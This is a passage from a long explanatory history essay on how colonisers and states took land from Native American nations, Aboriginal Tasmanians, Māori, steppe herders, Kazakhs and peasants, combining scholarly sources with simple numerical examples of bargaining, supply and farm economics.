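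The counts of treaties and battles are weaker evidence than they look. Treaties stopped in 1871 because Congress ended treaty-making, partly because the House resented paying for agreements that only the Senate approved. The government went on acquiring land by statute and presidential order. Friedman (2014) warns that many small fights probably went unrecorded, and since the Army kept many of the records, a bigger army may have left fuller ones. Private violence also continued after the public started paying for the fighting. CUNY Academic Commons' *Native Dispossession, Resistance, and Survival Beyond the Civil War* reports that state militias and armed settlers fought alongside the Army between 1861 and 1890.

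### Threats, debts and a single buyer

Kades accepts that fighting was rare but argues that the government combined raid and trade, using whatever mixture of force and purchase would get the land most cheaply. American negotiators bribed chiefs, bluffed, committed fraud and threatened war before signing treaties.

Kades illustrates the value of a threat with a game in which peace is worth 10 in total. If both sides refuse to give way, they fight, and the United States gets 2 and the Native nation gets nothing. If only the United States stands firm, it gets 9 of the 10, but if only the Native nation stands firm, it gets 7. Each side therefore gains a great deal by convincing the other that it would rather fight than compromise, even though neither would benefit from a fight.

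The law also kept prices down. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from Native nations. In the example above, competing buyers would push the price towards the 100 that the land is worth to settlers, while a single buyer could offer just over 10.

Settlement itself could lower the price further. Settlers cleared forests, let livestock loose and drove away game, and they brought the epidemics that had already killed so many people. If the loss of game cuts the land's value to its residents from 100 to 40, fighting is worth 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2 to them, so they would give up the land for nothing rather than go to war. Kades argues that Congress's rules for surveying and selling land sped this up by encouraging dense settlement along the frontier.

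Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) formally model this sort of pressure in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a price for the land, and a refusal leads to war. In the model, settlers use violence before bargaining because it lets them pay less. Outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price.

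Their model also accounts for how useful the payment is to the people who receive it. Suppose a nation needs compensation worth 10 before it will sell, but can use only half the money and goods that settlers offer. It will then hold out for 20. If it comes to depend entirely on settlers' goods, it can use the whole payment and will sell for 10. Trade that made a nation dependent on settlers' goods could therefore lower the price of its land.

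Some evidence suggests that the terms got worse as American power grew. The political scientist Arthur Spirling scored the language of land agreements from 1784 to 1911 and found that it grew harsher over the nineteenth century.

Some sellers got nothing from their treaties. In 1851, more than a hundred Native nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected all 18 treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the 8.5 million acres as well. One of California's senators explained that the reserved land held minerals and that the whole US Army could not keep miners out.

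### The Cherokee win in court and lose their land

In 1803 Jefferson set out his policy in a private letter (*President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*) to the governor of the Indiana Territory. Game was declining, so the government would encourage Native people to farm. Farmers would need less forest and would sell what they could spare. Jefferson would also be glad to see influential Native men run up debts at government trading houses, because people who could not pay became willing to give up land. He expected Native people either to become American citizens, which he thought the happier outcome, or to move west of the Mississippi. He remarked that the United States had "only to shut our hand to crush them".

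The Cherokee of the southern Appalachians did much of what this policy asked. Many had farmed before Europeans arrived, and by the 1820s they also used ploughs, raised livestock and ran mills. A wealthy minority grew cotton with enslaved Black workers. Sequoyah, a silversmith, invented a script for their language. The nation adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper the next year.

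Contrary to Jefferson's expectation, all this made the Cherokee less willing to sell. They had invested in their fields and houses, and their government could now refuse on everyone's behalf. Cherokee law made selling the nation's land without permission a capital crime. Clear property rights make bargaining easier in Anderson and McChesney's model, but they also help the owner refuse.

Georgia wanted Cherokee land for cotton, and the discovery of gold there in the late 1820s made it more valuable. The state claimed authority over Cherokee territory, and in 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the east. The Cherokee went to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear their case in 1831 because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign state. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*,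 the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

Georgia defied the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1835, federal officials signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokee who thought removal was inevitable. This group had no authority to sign, and the elected chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest in the names of most of the nation. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway. In 1838, about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded up those who had stayed, and some 16,000 Cherokee went west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of them died in the camps and on the journey, which became known as the Trail of Tears.

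This would appear in a count of treaties and battles as one treaty and no battles. The United States even promised $5 million for the land. Kades's continuum describes what happened much better than either "raid" or "trade".

Native communities in Michigan, where fewer settlers wanted the land, resisted removal more successfully, although their legal case was no better than that of the Cherokee. Only 651 of their roughly 8,000 people moved west. Some of the others saved the yearly payments from earlier treaties and bought land at public sales.

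The Cherokee survived as a people with a government. Those who went west rebuilt their courts, schools and newspaper in what is now Oklahoma, and several hundred who avoided removal formed the core of today's Eastern Band in North Carolina.

### Allotment

In the west, the General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, let the government take more land without a war or a treaty. The Act broke up land that Native nations held in common. The head of a household typically got 160 acres, and the government sold what was left to settlers as "surplus".

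On a reservation of 100,000 acres with 300 households, for example, the allotments would take up 48,000 acres and the government could sell the other 52,000. The law barred families from selling their plots for 25 years, but officials could later shorten this period for people they judged competent. Once it ended, owners had to pay property tax, and many sold their land or lost it for unpaid taxes. If families in the example sold or lost half their plots, the community would be left with 24,000 acres and would have lost 76 per cent of its land by legal means.

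The losses across the country were nearly as large. Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and, by the usual estimate, lost 90 million of them, or 65 per cent, before Congress ended the policy in 1934. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) also puts the loss at nearly two-thirds by the mid-twentieth century.

Allotment also made the remaining land hard to use. When an owner died without a will, the heirs usually got shares in the whole plot instead of separate pieces. If each owner had four heirs, a 160-acre plot would have 64 owners after three generations. Anyone who wanted to lease or farm it might need the consent of many of them. Settlers' farms lay scattered among the Native plots, which left tribes, counties and the federal government with overlapping powers.

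Supporters of allotment expected private ownership to turn Native people into independent farmers. English landowners had made the same argument for enclosing common fields. The Cherokee were exempt at first, but Congress extended allotment to them in 1898 and stripped their government of most of its powers before Oklahoma became a state in 1907. The Cherokee had now lost most of their land for the second time. In 2021, an Oklahoma court ruled that Congress had never formally abolished the Cherokee reservation. The ruling restored some of the Cherokee Nation's legal authority there but did not return the farms its people had lost.

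### Adding up the losses

Farrell, Burow and colleagues, in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), estimated that Native nations in the contiguous United States had lost 98.9 per cent of their land. They combined treaties, land claims, government maps and Indigenous nations' own records to compare each nation's earliest documented lands with its lands today.

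That figure counts shared land more than once. For example, a valley of 100 square kilometres used by three nations counts as 300. If one of them now has 3 square kilometres and the others have none, the loss is 99 per cent by this method, but 97 per cent if the valley counts once. When Farrell and colleagues counted each area once, they found that land with a documented Native presence shrank from about 7.0 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9 per cent.

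| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Land lost, counting shared land for each nation | 98.9% |
| Land lost, counting shared land once | 93.9% |
| Nations with no recognised land today | 42.1% |
| Share of historical land kept by the others, mean | 2.6% |
| Share of historical land kept by the others, median | 0.4% |
| Distance between historical and present land, mean | 239 km |
| Distance between historical and present land, median | 131 km |

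Nations without recognised land have not necessarily died out, as the Muwekma Ohlone show.

Old boundaries were often fluid or unrecorded, so Farrell and colleagues credited a nation with a whole county if it had a documented presence in any part of it. They measured present-day land much more precisely. This difference tends to exaggerate the loss, especially for small nations that used only a corner of a large county. But the records leave out some nations entirely, and Farrell and colleagues think they probably underestimated the historical total. Neither problem is big enough to change the general picture.

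The distances are harder to interpret. They are measured between every county where a nation once lived and every place where it has land now, not along the routes people took. A nation that lost its outlying territory but never moved would still show some distance. The average also hides extreme cases such as the Modoc, some of whom the government sent 2,565 kilometres from the borderlands of California and Oregon to Oklahoma.

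Today's tribal lands get 23 per cent less rain than the historical ones and have nearly two more days a year above 38°C. They are also 19 per cent less likely to lie over oil and gas. Officials are very unlikely to have planned this, since most of the major removals came before the first American oil wells. The results for farming are mixed, because the present lands are drier but also lower and flatter.

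By the twentieth century, the United States had paid some $800 million for Native land, according to the Independent Institute. Spread over the 7.0 million square kilometres in the historical total, that is about 46 cents an acre. From 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre. The comparison is rough, because the payments stretched over more than a century and the government paid nothing for some land. But it suggests that the government rarely paid what the land was worth to it.

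### Tasmania and New Zealand

The British landed in Tasmania in 1803, when the Aboriginal population was probably between 3,000 and 8,000. They treated the whole island as the Crown's to give away and bought none of it from its owners. At first there were few colonists, and some traded with Aboriginal people. Then sheep farming expanded rapidly. The number of colonists rose from about 2,000 in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824. In 1823 alone, the government made more than a thousand land grants, many of them on the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted.

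The war that followed lasted until 1831. Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists, and most historians think colonists killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people. Most specialists reject the much lower number that the writer Keith Windschuttle argued for in 2002. He could find good documents for only about 120 killings, but colonists who attacked a camp at night had good reason not to write it down.

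The colonial government declared martial law in 1828, and two years later it sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a long line. They captured two people. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded most of the survivors to leave, and about 200 went to a settlement on Flinders Island. Many seem to have expected to return home. Disease killed most of the group, and only 47 were still there when the settlement closed in 1847.

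The Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, although for a century books described the death of Truganini in 1876 as their end. Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait had children and grandchildren there. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island and recorded songs in her language, had eleven children and lived until 1905. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The community has revived a language from old word lists and recordings, and since 1995 the state has returned several areas of land, including part of the site of the first British settlement.

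In New Zealand, by contrast, the British negotiated a treaty in 1840. About 80,000 Māori lived there with only some 2,000 Europeans, and the Māori had muskets and decades of experience using them. More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, nearly all of them on the Māori text. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty, but the Māori text gave it only *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands.

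The treaty also gave the Crown the first right to buy any land Māori wanted to sell, which in practice made it the only buyer, much as *Johnson v. M'Intosh* had done in the United States. Between 1844 and 1864 the Crown bought about 34.5 million acres, most of the South Island, from the Ngāi Tahu people for £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. It also failed to set aside most of the reserves it had promised.

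By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori, and several North Island peoples had chosen a king to unite them and stop land sales. War broke out in 1860 and spread to the Waikato region in 1863. More than 10,000 British soldiers served. British taxpayers paid most of the cost, while the settlers stood to gain the land. This closely resembles the public army in the worked example. The British government grew tired of paying and began withdrawing its regiments in the mid-1860s.

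The colonial government confiscated about 3 million acres, though it later returned or paid for part of it. From 1865 a new court turned communal Māori ownership into shares held by named individuals, so buyers could persuade owners to sell one at a time. As with allotment, Māori lost more land this way than through the fighting. They held about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about a quarter by 1910.

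But Māori remained a large population with four seats in Parliament and a treaty they had never stopped citing. In 1975 Parliament set up a tribunal to hear complaints that the Crown had broken the treaty. Waikato-Tainui won a settlement worth NZ$170 million in 1995, and Ngāi Tahu won the same amount in 1998, a small fraction of the value of what each had lost. The Māori population fell to about 42,000 in 1896 and has since grown to nearly 890,000.

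The treaty did not stop the seizures, but it gave later generations a claim they could take to court. Nobody offered Aboriginal Tasmanians a treaty, probably because they had far fewer people and almost no firearms when the settlers came.

### Conquerors who wanted taxpayers

Some conquerors had good reasons to leave the land with its owners. Suppose an empire conquers a district of 10,000 farming households that can each pay 2 a year in tax, or 20,000 in all. If the local ruler collects the tax for 4,000, the empire keeps 16,000. If it sends its own officials at a cost of 12,000, it keeps only 8,000, so it will probably leave the ruler in place. But if settlers will pay 50,000 a year for the same land without its residents, the farmers are in danger of losing it.

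Indirect rule means governing a conquered people through their own rulers and institutions. An early example from the Americas is Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico that the Aztecs had never conquered. Its people fought the Spanish in 1519, then joined them and supplied thousands of soldiers for the capture of the Aztec capital. In return, the Spanish Crown let Tlaxcala keep its own governing council and nobles, and spared it from serving individual conquistadors. Tlaxcala still owed tribute, lost most of its people to epidemics and later lost land to Spanish estates. It survives as a Mexican state, with roughly the territory it had under Spanish rule.

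Tlaxcala had earned special treatment as an ally, but many other communities in central Mexico also kept their own councils and farmland, because the Spanish lived off their labour and tribute. Kades contrasts this with the United States, where farming families settled in large numbers and wanted the fields for themselves. The French in North America also had more peaceful relations with Native nations than the British did, and Kades suggests this was because French traders needed Native trappers.

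In India, the British governed hundreds of millions of people with fewer than 200,000 of their own. The East India Company made treaties under which a prince kept his throne and paid for the Company's troops, but gave up control of foreign affairs. In the 1840s and 1850s it began annexing states instead, often because a ruler had died without a natural heir. After a great rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over from the Company and promised to annex no more states. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princely states covered about two-fifths of India and held nearly a quarter of its people.

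The princes kept most of their privileges under this arrangement. Peasants stayed on the land, but they funded the prince's court and his payments to the British.

A conqueror's need for workers can also be deadly, as it was for the Taíno of the Caribbean, whom the Spanish could replace with enslaved Africans. Being useful protected people only while they were hard to replace. Georgia's cotton planters already had enslaved workers when they demanded Cherokee land, and Tasmania's sheep farmers had convicts. In New Zealand, early settlers relied on Māori farmers for much of their wheat and potatoes, but less so once there were enough settlers to farm for themselves.

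The princes of India also became replaceable after 1947, when the new Indian government could tax and govern their states with its own officials. Within about two years it had absorbed nearly all of the states, promising the rulers yearly allowances in exchange. It abolished the allowances in 1971.

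## Herders and the states beside them

Peasants could not move their fields, so an empire could tax them year after year. Herders were harder to tax because they could move their animals out of reach, and those on the grasslands north of China could also ride back and attack. From about 200 BC until the eighteenth century, Chinese governments fought these herders, walled them off or paid them to keep the peace, and sometimes fell to them.

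### How a million herders faced fifty million farmers

The anthropologist Thomas Barfield estimates that about a million steppe nomads faced a Han dynasty (202 BC to AD 220) with more than fifty million subjects (chapter in *Empires*, edited by Alcock, D'Altroy and colleagues, 2001). Khazanov, in *Nomads of the Eurasian Steppes in Historical Retrospective*, attributes the nomads' military strength to their lack of specialists. Farming states left war to professionals, but every ordinary male herder was a warrior, and daily life on horseback trained him to fight.

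If one herder in five could ride to war, a million herders could field 200,000 cavalry. A state of fifty million people could match that number by enlisting one person in 250, but its taxpayers would have to feed and equip the soldiers, whereas herders brought their own horses, weapons and food.

Chinese armies also had little to capture, because the herders had no cities and their land was no good for crops. The herders could also move out of sight until the invaders ran short of food. The Chinese hauled grain with oxen that ate grain themselves. If a cart carries 600 kg and travels 20 kilometres a day, and its oxen and driver eat 12 kg a day, a round trip to an army 250 kilometres away uses up half the load, and a round trip to one 500 kilometres away uses up all of it.

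In 133 BC, Emperor Wudi went to war with the Xiongnu, the herders who had united Mongolia. His armies won some battles and persuaded some tribes to defect, but each time they had to retreat within months for lack of supplies. By 90 BC the wars had nearly bankrupted the dynasty, and it stopped invading. Buying was cheaper than fighting, as it was for the early United States, but here the larger society paid for peace because war was so expensive.

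### Silk for peace

Barfield describes how the Xiongnu extracted goods from China. They raided to frighten the court, alternated war with peace to get more from it, and refused to occupy farmland that they would then have to defend. After they surrounded a Han army in 200 BC, the emperor agreed to treat their ruler as an equal and send him a princess and yearly gifts. The gifts peaked at nearly 100,000 litres of grain, 200,000 litres of wine and 92,000 metres of silk.

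That much grain would feed only about 400 people for a year. The gifts were mainly for the elite. A Xiongnu ruler could not easily tax people who could ride away, so he kept the tribal leaders loyal by sharing out Chinese luxuries. Ordinary herders wanted grain, cloth and metal, and they raided when China closed the border markets where they could trade animals for these goods. By about AD 50, payments to the nomads took 7 per cent of the Han government's revenue.

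Barfield calls the Xiongnu state a "shadow empire" because it depended on a rich, united China. When the Han dynasty collapsed in AD 220, the herders lost their markets, their subsidies and any provinces rich enough to loot. They built no empire as strong for three hundred years. In the eighth century the Uighurs, a later steppe people, sent cavalry to save the Tang dynasty from rebels. By 840 they were collecting 500,000 rolls of silk a year.

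In *Nomads and the Outside World* (1994), Khazanov agrees that herders depended on farmers. His main argument is that the more herders specialised, the more they needed outsiders. Drought or disease could suddenly destroy much of a herd, and nearly everyone on the steppe produced the same few things. East African cattle herders had no large farming states to exploit, and Khazanov notes that they lacked even stable leaders.

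But Khazanov doubts that steppe and Chinese empires rose and fell together. The Xiongnu state began when China was close to civil war, and the first Turkic empire arose at least thirty years before China reunited in the sixth century. The Uighurs helped the Tang but treated China as a hunting ground, which contributed to the dynasty's fall.

Khazanov and Barfield also differ over the Mongol conquest of China. Barfield considers it a rare exception to the usual pattern of extortion. Khazanov places it among a second type of nomadic state, in which herders moved in among farmers and ruled them, as the Seljuks did in the Middle East. Conquest could harm the herders' own society. The ruling family often came to side with its farming subjects, who paid most of the taxes, and in many of these states some herders settled while the rest became a marginal minority.

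Other historians reject the idea that nomads were needy. *Nomads and empires* (Cassegard 2011) summarises two of them. Nicola Di Cosmo points out that early Chinese walls ran through the middle of herders' pastures, which suggests that China was the side expanding. Christopher Beckwith argues that ordinary nomads were bigger, healthier and freer than peasants, and that some peasants fled to join them.

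These objections show that herders could feed themselves well, but not that their rulers could hold an empire together without outside income. Khazanov's dates count against the strict version of Barfield's argument, since steppe empires could begin while China was divided. A rich neighbour seems to have mattered more for keeping such an empire together than for starting one.

### The Comanche and the horse

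In the seventeenth century, the ancestors of the Comanche hunted bison on foot on the Great Plains and used dogs to carry their belongings. In 1680 the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico drove out the Spanish and seized most of their horses, which soon spread to other Native nations. Hämäläinen stresses in *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads* (2021) how much energy horses gave these nations. Horses lived on grass, whereas dogs ate food that people could have eaten.

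By 1763 the Comanche controlled some 650,000 square kilometres of the southern Plains. They had driven out Apache groups, many of whom also farmed along the rivers. At first the Comanche had few guns and suffered badly from attacks by better-armed neighbours. They overcame this by taking horses from Spanish settlements and trading them across the Plains for guns, powder, iron and maize. They sometimes raided one Spanish district while trading peacefully with the next, and officials regularly gave them gifts to keep them friendly. Raiders rarely took all of a ranch's horses, because they wanted the rancher to breed more.

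The Comanche population may have neared 40,000 in the late eighteenth century. By the 1840s, Comanche war parties were riding a thousand miles south of the centre of their territory, deep into Mexico. They brought back captives, mostly women and children, to herd horses and prepare hides. Hämäläinen estimates that the Comanche held about 2,000 people in slavery in the 1830s, probably more than a tenth of the population. That implies a population of no more than about 20,000, so the Comanche had probably lost around half their people while their power was still growing. Three smallpox epidemics between 1799 and 1816 account for much of the loss.

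Their prosperity also strained the land. Some 150,000 horses competed with bison for grass. The Comanche also killed vast numbers of bison for food and trade and let outsiders hunt on their land, according to a passage from Hämäläinen's earlier book *The Comanche Empire*, reproduced by Far Outliers (2015). A drought began in 1845 and lasted, with a break around 1850, until the mid-1860s. The herds shrank, and hunger and disease followed.

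The Comanche recovered briefly after the American Civil War, when the rains returned and millions of cattle roamed a weakened Texas. The US Army then attacked their winter camps, killed their horses and burned their food, while commercial hunters finished off the bison. By 1875 the Comanche, who had dominated the region for roughly a century, numbered about 1,700, nearly all of them on a reservation.

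Hämäläinen objects to calling such a power a "shadow empire", because that means judging nomads by what they lacked compared with farming states. He instead uses "kinetic empire" to emphasise that the Comanche ruled through movement and wanted resources rather than territory. Still, the Comanche got their guns and powder from outsiders, much as the Xiongnu got their silk.

### How the steppe closed

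The Dzungars, western Mongols who built a state in Central Asia in the seventeenth century, tried to keep up with their neighbours. According to Peter Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005), as Cassegard summarises it, they founded a capital, mapped their territory and adopted artillery. The Qing, the Manchu dynasty that had ruled China since 1644, still destroyed them in the 1750s.

Perdue's main explanation is that the Dzungars had nowhere left to retreat. Earlier herders could withdraw across the steppe after a defeat and rebuild. But Russia had been advancing from the north while the Qing advanced from the east, and the two empires settled their dealings with each other in the treaties of Nerchinsk (1689) and Kiakhta (1727). Barfield later gave a similar account. The Asian Review of Books' review of his *Shadow Empires* describes Russia and China catching the steppe peoples "in a pincer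 movement".

The Qing also got better at feeding armies far from home. Frog in Well's *Grain supply and military logistics in 18th century China* (2005), a historian's review of Perdue's book, explains that earlier governments had told frontier soldiers to grow their own grain, or had given a share of the salt monopoly to merchants who delivered it. The Qing instead distributed cash and drew on growing frontier trade. In Gansu, on the way to the steppe, a bumper harvest could lead to famine the next year because farmers could not afford to store cheap grain. State granaries helped solve this problem. In the cart example, a cart has 300 kg left after 500 kilometres and needs all of it to get home. If a depot there, filled from nearby harvests, supplied the food for the return trip, the cart could deliver the 300 kg to the army.

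The Dzungars were almost wiped out as a people. The nineteenth-century Chinese scholar Wei Yuan estimated that smallpox killed 40 per cent of them, Qing troops killed 30 per cent, and 20 per cent fled to the Russians or the Kazakhs. The Qing resettled the land with soldiers, farmers and other herders.

Khazanov puts more weight on firearms, large regular armies and the ships that took trade away from the caravans. Perdue replies that the Mongols adopted gunpowder too, and that overland trade in tea and furs between Russia and China remained important. Perdue is more convincing about the Dzungars, who had cannon and still lost. Khazanov's explanation works better for the nineteenth century, when factories made rapid-firing rifles and trains could supply an army without oxen that ate part of the load. Herders could buy rifles but couldn't build the factories or railways.

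The herders' military strength had rested on horses, bows and their enemies' difficulty supplying armies over long distances. It protected them only as long as those things decided wars. When they lost that strength, they also lost their subsidies and markets, because China had provided both largely to stop their raids.

Railways also brought farmers. By the First World War, more than a million peasants from European Russia had settled on the Kazakh steppe, often on the best-watered pasture. The Kazakhs who still moved with their animals had less land to fall back on in a bad year.

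### The Kazakh famine of 1930–33

In the late 1920s, only 23 per cent of Kazakhs were fully settled. Joseph Stalin's government wanted to turn the rest into collective farmers and workers, and to take grain and meat from the steppe for the cities. More than 1.5 million people died in the famine that followed, about a quarter of the population of Soviet Kazakhstan.

Most of the dead were Kazakhs, but the death toll is uncertain. Peripheral Histories' *Writing a Multiethnic History of the Kazakh Famine* cites a book by Kazakh historians that puts it at 1.5 to 2 million Kazakhs and 200,000 to 250,000 others. Becker and Li's *Long Shadows* gives a generally accepted range of a quarter to a half of the population and says that the chaos makes a precise estimate impossible. Hundreds of thousands of people fled to neighbouring republics and China, so a person missing from a later census had not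 necessarily died.

The government demanded grain even from herders who grew little or none, and many sold animals to buy it. If a sheep normally buys 40 kg of grain, a household that owes 400 kg would have to sell ten. But if thousands of households sell sheep at once while grain is scarce, a sheep might buy only 10 kg, and the household would have to sell forty. Officials also seized livestock for meat and for the new collective farms, where huge numbers of animals died for lack of fodder and shelter. By 1933 the republic had lost about nine-tenths of its animals.

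Forced settlement stopped the herders from moving, which was how they usually survived shortages. They had to wait in one place for food that often did not come. Drought in 1931 made things worse, but herders had survived many earlier droughts when they still had their animals and could move them elsewhere.

The famine affected survivors' families for decades. Becker and Li studied women whose mothers were born during it, and found that those from Kazakh families in the rural north and east were nearly 5 centimetres shorter than they would otherwise have been. The Wilson Center's *The Kazakh Famine of 1930-33 and the Politics of History* notes that the famine made Kazakhs a minority in their own republic, and that they regained a slim majority only after independence in 1991.

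The historian Sarah Cameron argues in Voices on Central Asia that the famine also changed what it meant to be Kazakh. Kazakhs had identified themselves largely by their nomadic way of life, and a national identity tied to Soviet Kazakhstan mostly replaced that older identity. The Kazakhs survived as a people and now have their own state, but most lost their old livelihood within about four years.

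### Herders today

The United Nations declared 2026 the International Year of Rangelands and Pastoralists. Rangelands cover nearly half of the Earth's land surface, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Everything you ever wanted to know about rangelands and pastoralists* (2026). The agency's definition includes potential grazing land, so herders use a smaller area than that. They manage about a billion animals.

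Nobody has a reliable count of herders. Published estimates range from tens of millions to about 500 million, depending partly on whether they include people who also farm or who keep their animals in one place.

In dry country, moving can let herders keep more animals on the same land. Suppose rain falls in only one of two valleys each year, and that the wet valley can feed 100 cattle and the dry one 20. Herders who can move between the valleys can keep 120 cattle. If a fence confines half the herders to each valley, each group can safely keep only the 20 that its valley can feed in a dry year, or 40 in all. Governments have nevertheless often tried to settle herders, on the grounds that moving is backward and wasteful.

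Field studies broadly support this. Wilson and Clarke found that in Sudan's South Darfur in the 1970s, cows in migrating herds calved more often and lost fewer calves than cows in settled herds. Some of the difference may be because owners with stronger animals were more likely to migrate. In 1983 Breman and de Wit reported that mobile herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, produced at least as much animal protein per hectare as ranches in similarly dry parts of Australia and the United States. But the herders produced much less per worker, so using the land well did not make them rich.

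FAO warns that competing land uses are limiting herders' movements and estimates that about half of rangelands are degraded. Its goals for the international year include secure access to land and support for mobility, but governments do not have to adopt them.

Herders now compete for land with conservation and tourism, as well as with farming and mining. In June 2022, Tanzanian security forces marked out 1,500 square kilometres of Maasai grazing land in Loliondo, beside the Serengeti, as a game reserve. They shot and injured protesters, and a police officer was killed. The government said it was protecting wildlife and water sources. Maasai villages had already sued over the 2017 evictions there. The East African Court of Justice dismissed their case in September 2022, but in 2023 appeal judges ordered a new hearing.

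## Peasants and craft workers beside industry

Farmers had displaced many foragers and herders, but in industrialising countries peasants were now the ones in the slower-growing economy. Karl Marx expected them to disappear. He wrote that peasants who worked their own farms would either become small employers or lose their land and work for wages. In 1894, Engels told socialists in *The Peasant Question in France and Germany* that large-scale production would run over small farms "as a train runs over a pushcart".

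The German Marxist Karl Kautsky developed the economic argument in his 1899 book on the agrarian question. Lenin reviewed it that year and thought Kautsky had proved that large farms were technically superior. According to Kautsky, small farms lasted only because peasants worked much harder than hired labourers and lived on less.

The Russian economist Alexander Chayanov started from much the same observation but reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Theory of Peasant Economy* (1966), a translation of work from the 1920s, he argues that family farms can survive in conditions that would bankrupt a farm that pays wages.

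### Why a family can outlast a firm

Suppose a farm needs three workers and earns 240 a year after paying for seed, fodder and repairs. Each worker could earn 100 in town. A firm would have to pay 300 in wages to keep them, so it would lose 60 a year and eventually close. A family working the farm itself would pay no wages, so it would have the whole 240 to live on.

The family would do better in town only if its members could find work there. If each has a 0.7 chance of a job, they can expect 3 × 0.7 × 100 = 210 between them, so they stay. At 0.9, they can expect 270, so they leave. How long the farm lasts depends on the town's demand for workers, as well as on how efficient larger farms are.

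In Chayanov's theory, a peasant family keeps working until the drudgery of another hour outweighs what the extra produce is worth to it. Unlike the example above, the theory does not put a market price on the family's time. A family with many small children needs more, so it works harder. Chayanov (1966), in *On the Theory of Non-Capitalist Economic Systems*, calls this effort "self-exploitation". Swiss farms with little land, for example, tripled the intensity of their cultivation. They earned much less per unit of labour, but could employ the whole family.

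Chayanov also found that peasants who were short of land paid more for it than its ordinary rental value. Suppose an extra field would yield 50 a year and need work that would cost 40 in wages. A firm could pay at most 10 in rent. A family whose members would otherwise be idle could pay 30 and still be 20 better off.

Family farms can produce more when prices fall. If a family needs 100 in cash for taxes and tools, it must sell 50 sacks of grain at 2 each. At 1.60 each, it must sell 62.5 sacks or do without something. *The Chayanovian Alternative* explains that the extra work might lose money for anyone who had to pay wages for it, but peasants who accept it can survive in a depressed market. In an essay published by the Russian political party Yabloko, the sociologist Teodor Shanin cites evidence from developing countries that peasants could outcompete well-funded farms that relied on hired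 workers.

Kautsky and Chayanov largely agreed that peasant farms survived because their owners worked long hours for little pay, but they disagreed about how long this could last. A farm's survival therefore doesn't show that its owners are doing well.

Chayanov admitted that his theory fitted thinly populated countries best, especially those where peasants could easily buy or rent land. It was never tested against Marx's prediction in Russia, because by 1937 the Soviet state had forced most peasants into collective farms, although Engels had ruled out taking small farms by force. The secret police arrested Chayanov in 1930, and the state executed him in 1937.

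### Half a billion small farms

The world still has more than 608 million farms, according to *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?* (Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini, 2021). About 510 million of them, or 84 per cent, are smaller than two hectares.

| Farm size | Share of farms | Share of farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | 70% | 7% |
| 1–2 hectares | 14% | 4% |
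| 2–5 hectares | 10% | 6% |
| Over 50 hectares | 1% | more than 70% |

Marx and Kautsky were wrong about the number of small farms, which grew in poorer countries during the twentieth century. They were closer to the truth about land becoming concentrated in large farms, but the land figures exaggerate how far these farms dominate because they include enormous, dry ranches in countries like Australia. Lowder and colleagues estimate that farms under two hectares produce roughly 35 per cent of the world's food by value on about 12 per cent of its farmland.

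The number of farms worldwide may fall from 616 million in 2020 to 272 million in 2100, according to a projection by Zia Mehrabi reported in Pro Farmer's *Farms Consolidating Globally*. The University of Colorado Boulder, where Mehrabi works, says consolidation could begin to outpace the creation of new farms by 2050 in much of Asia, Latin America and North Africa, and later in sub-Saharan Africa. The projection relies on the past link between economic growth and migration to cities, so it could be wrong if future growth creates fewer jobs.

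In rich countries this change happened long ago. France had about 2.3 million farms in 1955 and about 390,000 in 2020. Farming employed more than a quarter of French workers in the mid-1950s and employs less than 3 per cent today. In the United States, very large farms have expanded over the past four decades mainly by displacing midsize ones, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Bigger Farms, Bigger Problems*.

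### Enclosure in England

Many English smallholders and labourers lost access to land well before factories could employ them all. In 1750, the land in over a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Farmers owned strips scattered across large open fields. Villagers could graze animals on the stubble after the harvest, and on the commons they could keep livestock, cut turf for fuel and dig clay for building. Enclosure abolished these shared rights and gave each owner a compact private block.

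At first, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner's consent. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* explains that Parliament later let the owners of three-quarters of the land, by value, petition to enclose the parish over their neighbours' objections. For example, in a 1,000-acre parish where all the land was equally valuable, four people with 200 acres each could enclose the parish even if forty others with five acres each refused.

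Small owners also had to pay their share of the surveying, fencing and legal fees. These costs averaged at least £12 an acre, so a farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times the farm's yearly income. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, suggest that some people had to sell their land because they could not borrow enough.

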